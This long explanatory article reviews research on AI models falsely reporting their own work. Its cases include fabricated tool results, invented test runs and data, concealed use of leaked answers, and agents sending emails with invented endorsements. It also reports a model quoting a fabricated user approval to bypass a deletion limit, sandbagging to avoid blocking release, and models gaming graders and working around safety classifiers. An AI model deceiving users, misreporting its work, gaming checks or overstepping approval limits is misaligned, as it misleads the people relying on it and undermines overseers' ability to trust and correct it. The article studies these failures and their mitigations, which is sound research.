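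Simulating the tools seems to have mattered much less. Gurram had four OpenAI models attempt another 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference was largest for GPT-4.1, at 23.8% and 15%. In 33 cases a model fabricated a result in one condition but not the other, and in 23 of these the two runs had diverged over whether to call a tool at all, before any tool had returned a result.

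Ordinary grading can miss this kind of failure. On a set of normal runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a simple program searched its answers for words from a reference text, but only 5.6% when Gurram checked its tool calls and the values it reported. The reference texts only described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai"), so an answer that mentioned Mumbai could pass with an invented temperature. Human graders who saw the same reference texts also accepted eight invented results in a sample of 85.

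### A tool that ran on the wrong input

Gurram also tested what happens when the tool runs but gets the wrong request. After the model wrote its first call, the harness secretly changed one detail, so that a request for the weather in London, for example, returned the weather in Manchester. The model saw only the result. Of 277 tasks that models had solved without interference, they failed 186 when the altered call ran without an error. It was rare for a model to notice the problem and repeat the call.

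Gemini 2.0 Flash looked robust in the same experiment because its error rate hardly changed. That rate was already about 95%, because the model almost never ran a tool that the experimenters could tamper with. Anyone testing how well agents cope with bad tool results should therefore confirm that the agents received some.

### Describing work that has failed

A model can also have working tools, see a failure and leave it out of its report. Anthropic tested this by giving models records of coding sessions in which something had clearly gone wrong. Tests had failed, a requested feature was missing, or the agent had made a design decision without approval. A final message asked the model to summarise its work, sometimes with encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The model failed if it didn't mention the problem.

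Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than every other Claude model in the comparison. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's review of the system card, reports rates of 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

As with the 500 tool prompts, Anthropic selected hard cases. The sessions came from training runs in which the original model had misled the user in its summary, so an older model's rate of over 50% doesn't mean it misdescribed half of its everyday work.

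The new model's low rate is also limited evidence. The model was summarising sessions that another model had produced, so it had made none of the decisions and spent no effort on them, although the conversations presented the work as its own. The sessions were also shorter than real ones with similar failures. A model might be less candid at the end of its own long session. Anthropic believes that the ranking of models carries over to real use, which is a weaker claim than saying that the rates do.

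Honest reports can still differ in how clearly they describe a fault. In another of Anthropic's tests, a script calculated the average age of 42 users and counted two missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros as the script's "convention", but said they pulled the figures down and offered to change it. The reported average was 35.24, but without the zeros it would have been 37. Neither model hid anything, but a hurried reader would be more likely to get the right average from Opus 4.8.

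### Research that can't be carried out

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that they couldn't honestly complete. The models could run code, work with files and write a report, and they could also quit with an explanation. Each model attempted 33 tasks once, three for each of 11 kinds of trap. Human annotators read the reports and logs. They rated 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as misconduct and another 43 as flawed, for a combined rate of 34.2%.

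In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a data file that had column headings but no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows of sensor readings, described the condition of four machines that appeared nowhere in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule. In another, Qwen3.5 needed to call an outside service but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply in the service's format, including a message number, and then analysed it.

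Some of the traps, such as those that test whether a model mistakes correlation for cause, have little to do with process claims. The four most relevant kinds involve missing data, steps missing from the source notes, tools or procedures that the agent can't use as instructed, and claims to have finished reconciling figures. These four kinds account for 22 of the 36 cases of misconduct. They were tested in 84 runs, so the rate was 26%.

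According to Yang and colleagues, all seven models made up data in all three missing-data tasks and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Annotators rated 7 of those 21 runs as misconduct and another 10 as flawed. The other four received neither rating, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's premise that stopping was the only correct response.

Disclosure makes a large difference to the reader. The statement "The file was empty, so I simulated 2,400 readings to show how the analysis would work" accurately describes what the model did, even if it isn't what the user wanted. The combined rate of 34.2% includes such reports, so the misconduct rate is a better measure of how often models make false claims.

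Yang and colleagues also removed the wording that pressed the agent to complete the task. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. The pressure in the prompt therefore seems to have caused most of the concealment, while the tendency to make up missing data came from the models. A user who writes "Don't stop until the report is finished" may create the same pressure. Adding "If something is missing, tell me and stop" would at least make it acceptable to stop.

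The benchmark is a poor basis for ranking the models. Kimi 2.5 clearly did worst, with 12 cases of misconduct, but Claude had 1, GPT-5.2 had 2 and DeepSeek had 3, and those differences are too small to rank the three with only one attempt per task.

### Using an answer that was lying around

A model can also finish the work without saying how. In a test for the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the project. The fix might be in a newer copy of a software package, or in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Anthropic checked whether the model told the user where its answer came from.

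Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Anthropic calculates this rate both as a share of all tasks and as a share of tasks where the model found the answer, and the sentence reporting the 70.1% doesn't specify which it is. It is probably the share of all tasks, because Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 below Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on it, while *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that once the model copies an answer, it discloses this less often than older models do. Either way, the rate among tasks where it found the answer is at least 70.1%, because excluding the other tasks can only raise it. The sample was small, and the differences from Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 were not statistically significant.

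In Anthropic's automated audit, the same model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The two findings are compatible, since a copied fix can be complete and correct, and may even be more likely to work than one the model wrote itself. But "I fixed the bug" misleads the user about what the model can do alone. If the fix came from a change that a colleague had reversed for a reason, the user also misses a useful warning.

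An earlier test suggests that the wording of the instructions affects disclosure here too. Anthropic had models solve problems on its internal systems, where they could come across answers they weren't supposed to see. When the instructions called using such answers "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention using them. Even when the instructions told models to report any leak, Mythos 5 didn't do so in about 25% of the sessions where it had seen one. Asking the models in a follow-up message whether they had seen leaked information worked better, and they admitted it in the vast majority of cases.

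## False reports of checking in transcripts, training runs and real use

In April 2025 the research group Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code. Human testers and AI agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet talked to it, and Transluce searched the transcripts for false claims the model made about its actions. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one of these, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its reply.

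When users challenged such claims, o3 often defended them. In one conversation, it presented a large number as prime and said a program had tested it. When the user replied that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. That excuse could do more damage than the original claim, because a user who accepts it will ask for the correct number and trust that one too.

The testers were looking for this behaviour, so the 71 transcripts show that it happened but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The model is also old. Later evidence comes from training records, simulated users and real work.

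### Final reports in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each attempt is called an episode, and many end with a report on the work. For its Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran a classifier over the training episodes of every model it had released since Opus 4.6 to flag those where the final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the flagged share was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

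Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so nearly everything it flags is a false report, but it misses other false reports. "All the tests passed" is a clear contradiction if the log contains a failed run and nothing after it. "I went through the edge cases carefully" probably isn't, because a model can think about edge cases without leaving a log entry. "The tests pass" can be literally true even if the model ran only three tests out of forty.

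Some false reports are hard to spot even for someone looking for them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) tested whether models would cheat on tasks designed to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the few runs marked as cheating at first looked like grading mistakes. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's code differed only slightly from those it had reported, but enough to change what the solution did.

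If newer models' false reports are subtler, the classifier will catch a smaller share of them. The measured drop from 0.59% to 0.18% could occur without any real improvement if the classifier caught 60% of Opus 4.6's false reports and only 18% of Mythos 5.1's, since both models would then have a true rate of about 1%. Such a large difference in catch rates seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

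The rates also come from models partway through training, not the finished versions that people use. They cover all false reports about the work, not just invented checks.

### False completion claims with simulated users

Anthropic tests finished models with an automated audit in which an investigator model plays the user and a judge model scores the transcript. One of the audit's several dozen measures, "false completion claims", covers saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did better on this measure than its predecessors.

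The score can't be converted into a rate of false claims because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every measure, including conversations with no task to complete. If only a tenth of the situations gave the model something it could falsely claim to have finished, even frequent false claims in those situations would barely change the average. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models.

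Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the two investigators. If it tends to accept a certain kind of unsupported claim, it may overlook that kind of claim in its successor's transcripts. The audit has few very long sessions, even though they give a model more work to misreport. Anthropic lists impossible tasks as another area that needs more coverage.

### What agents told people

In AI Village, language models, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how these agents reported their work. The models date from 2025, and Tekofsky collected examples instead of drawing a random sample, but the records show how a false report can develop over many messages.

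Working toward a goal of reducing poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that tells people which benefits they can claim. The Claude agents then emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that Heifer had found the tool valuable, had tested how fast it loaded, and was deploying it around the world.

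The speed test had taken place, but o3 had run it. A charity that read the email would have thought the test was independent, when an agent had tested its own team's product. This is a different failure from inventing a check, and searching the log for a speed test would not expose it, because the log contains one.

The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks for this goal and a later one, which was to promote a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, and GPT-5 sent seven that included invented endorsements. The Claude agents' emails about the game were also mostly accurate at first and became less accurate after the first five to ten, so seven emails are too few for a fair comparison.

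The agents also exaggerated to one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. When users called for a public vote on whether o3 should remain leader, o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the numbers and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

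Newer models have also made false reports in real use. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes failures found in a review of 886 sessions of internal use. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A colleague who knows that a check takes seconds will assume that a flat statement rests on one, so the model could mislead people without writing "I checked".

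In two later incidents inside the company, Fable 5.1 made up statements from people. In one, a deletion would free computing power needed for an experiment, but it required the user's explicit approval. Anthropic reports that the model met this requirement by quoting a message the user had never written, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please". In the other, the model had to count alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that someone, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero.

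### Accurate tables, invented explanations

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a fictional investment firm's documents. A typical question requires several linked steps, such as finding which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date and then checking whether those rules allowed a purchase. In the "clean" condition, the model received only the documents that contained the answer. In the "buried" condition, it had to find them in the full collection. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

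| | Right: clean | Right: buried | Average confidence: clean | Average confidence: buried | Tool calls: clean | Tool calls: buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 98.5 | 97.7 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 91.8 | 88.2 | 7.0 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 91.5 | 88.9 | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 92.4 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 99.9 | 93.8 | 9.8 | 22.9 |
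| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 95.6 | 94.5 | 12.6 | 19.9 |

The confidence columns combine the averages that Sánchez gives for groups of answers. They leave out 14 wrong answers that came without a number.

When the evidence was buried, every model made many more tool calls and got fewer answers right, and its confidence fell less than its accuracy. As in Kale's search experiments, extra tool calls meant that the search was harder, not that the answer was more reliable.

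Low confidence was still a useful warning from some models. In the buried condition, Qwen gave ten answers a confidence below 60, and all ten were wrong, while 93% of its answers at 90 or above were right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or above, and 81% of those were right, so its confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

These accuracies are probably too low, because the grader rejected some right answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also faulty, and without them only Qwen's and Gemini's drops in accuracy were clearly larger than chance. Of the wrong buried answers that came with a confidence score, 72% had a score of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowers that share to about 50%, which is still high for answers that a user would have good reason to accept.

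The case of fabrication came up by accident, while Sánchez was using Fable 5 to help prepare the paper. The model presented tables of results that matched the data files. In the same session and the same tone, it falsely stated that a certain script generated the study's hardest questions and that the paper had no test of long chains of reasoning. It also wrote, still in that tone, a critique in the style of a hostile reviewer, based on a description of the study's design that it had never verified.

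Sánchez noticed that the account of the design was inconsistent and checked the documents. The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, and the author was also the user, so it can't establish how often this happens. But it illustrates why checking a few numbers in a reply is a poor test of the rest. A reader who compared the tables with the data files would have found them correct and might reasonably have trusted the explanation beside them. None of the three inventions included the words "I checked", but the model implied that it had checked by describing a script as if it had read it.

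### Why a model would invent a check

One explanation is imitation. People often write "I ran this on my laptop and got 7", usually truthfully, and a model that learns from such sentences can produce similar ones without having run anything. This fits both o3's claim about a MacBook and an email in which Sonnet 4.5 told a video-game channel that it had followed the channel's videos "for years". Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on broadly similar text make false reports at very different rates. Opus 4.6's flagged rate was three times that of Mythos 5.1.

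Training rewards could explain some of the difference. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report that the tests passed, 0.4 for an honest report that the tests couldn't run, and 0 for an invented pass that it catches. Inventing a pass then earns more on average than the honest report if the grader catches fewer than 60% of inventions. Training would strengthen the habit of inventing passes even if the model never calculates this.

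Anthropic found that at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the instructions hadn't mentioned one. However, the share stayed fairly constant as training continued, and Anthropic thinks most such reasoning doesn't lead to any attempt to exploit the grader. These findings don't show that thinking about a grader caused the model's false reports.

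A third possibility is that the model has lost the record of what it did. Transluce pointed out that o3's private reasoning was removed from the conversation after each turn. If a user then asked how it had found a number, the model could see the number but not the reasoning behind it. Instead of admitting that it couldn't tell, o3 made up a method. This explains o3's defences of its claims better than the original claims, which it made while the reasoning was still available.

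An agent with a written memory can lose the origin of a fact in the same way. Tekofsky found that o3 had an unusual habit of inventing placeholder data when it couldn't find real data. Its notes might at first describe the data as made up, but the agents' memories get compressed over time, and a shorter version may keep the data and drop the description. In a later session, the agent will then report the data as real because nothing in its notes marks it as invented.

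But lost records don't explain the emails about Heifer, because Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim that Heifer had validated the tool. The model used the claim. Tekofsky suggests that it held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. It may also matter that only the claim of validation was useful in a promotional email. When Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for the puzzle game, it wrote in its reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

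Finally, the prompt may imply that the model has a tool. "Run this and tell me what it prints" leaves no obvious place for "I can't", and in the earlier tests with missing tools, models often answered as if they had them. But the Village agents supplied testimonials from teachers that nobody had asked for, so prompts like this don't explain every false report.

These causes can work together. In o3's case, imitation could have led it to mention the laptop, a request for a tested number could have prompted the false report, and the missing reasoning could have led it to invent more when the user objected. Separating these causes would require experiments that vary one at a time, for example by leaving o3's reasoning in the conversation and asking the same question again.

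### Are they lies?

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe to be false, and most philosophers also require an intent to deceive. A model that reports invented data in good faith, because its notes no longer show that the data was invented, isn't lying. Cases are harder to judge when the model had enough information to know that its report was false.

One argument is that o3 was improvising a role. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Nature* in 2023 that people think of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, o3 was playing a helpful programmer. Programmers have laptops, so the character had one, and when a user asked about it, o3 added details as an improvising actor would. The MacBook detail supports this reading, because a model trying to deceive people would probably not choose a claim that almost everyone knows is false.

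Unlike a theatre audience, a user who asks for a tested prime number hasn't agreed to any fiction, and will use the number. Role-play also describes only how the model came to make the false claim, which leaves open whether the model, like an actor, registers that the claim is false.

A model's visible reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew a claim was false. In 2024 OpenAI used a monitor to read the reasoning in more than 100,000 simulated conversations with o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model. In 0.38% of them, the reasoning suggested that the model knew it was giving a false answer, mostly when it had been asked for references it couldn't look up. Tekofsky reports that 16 models had run in AI Village for dozens to hundreds of hours each, and no one had noticed an agent state an intention to lie and then do so. This is limited evidence that the agents never lied deliberately, since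 a model can make something up without first writing that it will.

Anthropic instead examined the model's internal activity with a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes in words the activity at a given point in a text. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 had no tool for running code. But after writing two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The descriptions of its activity at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

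This is the best evidence so far that a model can register that a check is invented while reporting it. But the autoencoder's descriptions are also generated text and can be wrong. Anthropic mostly applied the autoencoder to conversations its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the example can't show how common this is. Registering that a claim is false is also only the first part of the definition of lying, and the descriptions don't show that the model wanted the user to believe the claim.

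But the same investigation also found cases in which the model took an important step the user hadn't asked for, while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. If a model in that state told the user "You approved this", it would be mistaken, not lying. Fable 5.1's invented quotation about deletions could be either a lie or a mistake, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

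Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. When Sánchez confronted Fable 5, it wrote that its claims were not errors of memory and that it had invented them "to sound complete". That may be true, but a model that can invent a test run can also make up its reasons for doing so. By then a confession was the expected reply, just as an excuse had been in o3's conversation.

Whether a model lied about testing a program or was confused makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the program, because an untested program is just as likely to fail either way. The distinction matters more to developers. A model that registers that it made up the test already has the information it needs to report honestly, but if the model has lost the record of what it ran, developers need to give it a better one.

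### What the rates can tell a user

A user who reads "I ran the tests and they passed" wants to know how often such reports are false in work like theirs, but none of the published figures measures that directly.

Collections of chosen cases, such as Transluce's transcripts or the conversations that Anthropic examined with the autoencoder, show what can go wrong and sometimes how. They can't show how often it happens, because they have no useful denominator. A search for false claims could find 71 involving a laptop whether the rate in ordinary use was high or very low.

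Simulations allow a fair comparison because every model faces the same situations, but a model may notice it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses readings of internal activity from Anthropic's audits. In 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts and 43% of Mythos 5.2's, the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting the direction or size of the effect.

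In one task designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. If the same is true of false reports of checking, simulations will make the newest models look more honest than they are in real work. Nobody has shown that it is, and the cheating result comes from a single task, which peralice picked because it seemed likely to produce a difference.

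Records of natural work avoid that problem, but the rates they give depend on the unit counted. In monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around its safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user wanted, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is normally one response, and an agent may produce a hundred of them in a session. If each incident fell in a separate session, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 1% of hundred-completion sessions contained one.

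The rate of false reports also depends on how often the work fails, because a model whose tests passed can truthfully report a pass. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.18% of training episodes for Mythos 5.1. Suppose it caught one false report in five. The true rate would then be 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000 episodes. If the model failed 1,000 of those 10,000 tasks, and every false report claimed success after a failure, it would have falsely reported success on 9% of the tasks it failed.

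| | Tasks that fail | Failures reported as successes | Real successes | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier work | 1,000 | 90 | 9,000 | 1% |
| Harder work | 5,000 | 450 | 5,000 | 8% |

The model is equally honest in both rows, misreporting 9% of its failures. But one in twelve of its reported successes would be false on the harder work, compared with one in a hundred on the easier work. Someone who gives it harder work should therefore trust its reports of success less, even if the developer's published rate hasn't changed, and has more to gain from opening the log.

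## Training and record-keeping that tie claims to checks

Most users never open a log, so developers have to make a model's claims reliable before anyone reads them. They can train the model to state its confidence honestly or to report its own failures. They can also have the harness compare the model's answer with the record of its tool calls.

### Why models learn to guess

When developers train a model to reason by reinforcement learning, they usually give it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a model with a 5% chance of being right therefore does best to guess. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it loses nothing by saying 99% every time.

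Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - \lambda\,(c-y)^2$$

They set the weight λ to 1, so a fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

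$$p - \lambda\left[p(1-p) + (c-p)^2\right]$$

The term in brackets is the average Brier penalty from the first section, so honest confidence again gives the highest average reward, whichever answer the model chooses. With λ = 1, that reward is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties for misstated confidence would encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

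Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model without tools, on HotpotQA questions that came with eight paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, much as a search can miss the right page. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE |
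|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding right answers alone made calibration worse on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself, since asking the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

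An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers when it attempted the same question repeatedly.

### How an honest model can stop trying

When the average reward is *p*², a weak model gains little by improving. If its chance of being right rises from 10% to 20%, its average reward rises by 0.10 when only right answers count, but by 0.03 under the Brier penalty (0.04 − 0.01). A strong model that goes from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 under the same penalty.

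Overconfidence makes this worse. An attempt scores *p*² − (*c* − *p*)² on average, which is negative whenever the stated confidence *c* is more than twice the true chance *p* of being right. A model that is right 30% of the time and says 95% averages −0.33. Its best option is to keep trying and say 30%, which averages 0.09, but saying 0% would also be a big improvement. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both score 0, so the model gains nothing by finding the right one.

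This may be what happened when Xuan and colleagues used the reward to train small models that search. They compared it with two alternatives. One was the same formula with λ = 1/3. The other, which they call a *margin-separated* reward, has separate weights for right and wrong answers:

$$R = y\left[1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-c)^2\right)\right] - (1-y)\,\beta_2c^2$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states. To find the best confidence, set the derivative of the average reward to zero:

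$$2\beta_1p(1-c) - 2\beta_2(1-p)c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

For any *p* between 0 and 1, this equals *p* only if the two weights are equal. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 67% confidence, so the reward trains it to be overconfident. With equal weights β, honest confidence earns an average of *p* + β*p*². A weak model therefore gains at least as much from improving as it would if it were rewarded only for right answers.

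The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.94 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.70 |

With the full Brier penalty, the model had by far the best calibration but about half as many right answers. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.091, and they match like this when nearly every stated confidence is 0 or 1. On that assumption, the model was certain of about 31% of its answers, and 71% of those were right. It gave zero confidence to the rest, almost all of which were wrong. A model can lower its ECE by giving wrong answers with zero confidence, so anyone choosing between these versions by ECE alone would pick the least useful one.

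Stronger models lost less accuracy. Under the full penalty, Qwen2.5-7B got 65.2% of Natural Questions right, compared with 61.1% when only right answers counted. But on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 24.4% with the full penalty and 40.7% without it. Damani and colleagues saw no such fall, perhaps because their model already got 40% of the training questions right before training.

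Xuan and colleagues conclude that calibration training needs a strict margin between right and wrong answers. The λ = 1/3 version has one too, since a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. In fact, with equal weights the margin-separated reward is the Brier reward multiplied by a constant:

$$R = (1+\beta)\left[y - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(c-y)^2\right]$$

At β = 1/2, it is exactly 1.5 times the λ = 1/3 reward, so the two versions' similar scores are unsurprising. The choice of weights probably matters more than that of formula.

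### Live search and code

The search models trained with a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. They might have learned only that their searches usually fail, and so to lower their confidence by a fixed amount, which would make them too cautious with a better search engine. Xuan and colleagues tested this by connecting them to a commercial web search service. On SimpleQA Verified, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 37% to 76%, matching the version trained only on right answers. The researchers report that the margin-separated reward still improved calibration.

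The results with code were mixed. In a separate training run, the margin-separated reward lowered the 3B model's ECE on MATH-500 from 0.15 to 0.06, but, as the section on running code noted, its ECE on AIME stayed above 0.5. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model's reasoning. Those limits can explain why the model couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but not why its confidence was so high overall. The ordinary version solved only about a fifth of the AIME problems, and a model with that success rate could bring its ECE close to zero by assigning 20% confidence to every answer. This model apparently hadn't learned that it usually fails on competition problems.

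These rewards depend only on the answer and the stated confidence. A model that skipped the search, gave its true confidence of 70% and added "I looked this up" would get the same reward if it instead said it was answering from memory. Making models honest about what they checked requires a different method.

### Confessions

If a model earns its reward by taking a shortcut, training also encourages it to hide the shortcut in its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A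 model that cheats and then admits to cheating therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for the confession.

In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided in its private reasoning to approximate, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it admitted that it had missed the word counts.

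OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage counts all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of failures it hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it broke instructions in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it broke them in half.

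The model could in principle lie in its confession too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. When it confesses, though, the model can simply show how it cheated. Even if a lie would fool the confession grader half the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts an honest account more than half the time.

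An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. It used the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions on word-count tasks. The grader was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to fool it with false labels. Meanwhile, that model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. A grader can recognise an honest admission that the counts are wrong even if it can't count the words itself.

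It is less clear whether the training made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after. According to Barak and colleagues, the main change was that the model more often said outright that it had broken an instruction, which could be a gain in thoroughness rather than honesty. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the model's confessions appeared to get worse after training. It usually admitted giving wrong answers, but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid a high score that would have stopped its release.

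Most of the remaining failures happened when the model was confused. This limits how well confessions can expose false process claims, because a model that wrongly believes it ran the tests won't confess to skipping them. The false claim also stays in the answer the user reads unless the developer acts on the confession. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer truthfully only about the kinds of failure developers thought to ask about.

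Two projects use variations of this idea. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved, which cut GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is off while the model writes its main answer, so developers can make the reporter as suspicious as they like without affecting the model's ordinary work.

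### Signed receipts

A harness can record which tools ran without relying on the model. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness issues a receipt for every call. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, and key facts such as the number of results. The harness signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.

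The model then labels each claim in its answer by source, using labels from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. For an email assistant, "Alice sent you three emails" would be labeled direct tool output, while "Alice seems worried" would be labeled an inference. Other labels cover outside sources, searches that found nothing, and claims with no evidence. A program compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well the evidence supports each one.

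Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with errors inserted into them and 600 without.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the model never opened | 78.4% |

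The paper gives an overall rate of 91%, but each type had the same number of cases, so the average should be 87%. The system also flagged 4% of the correct responses.

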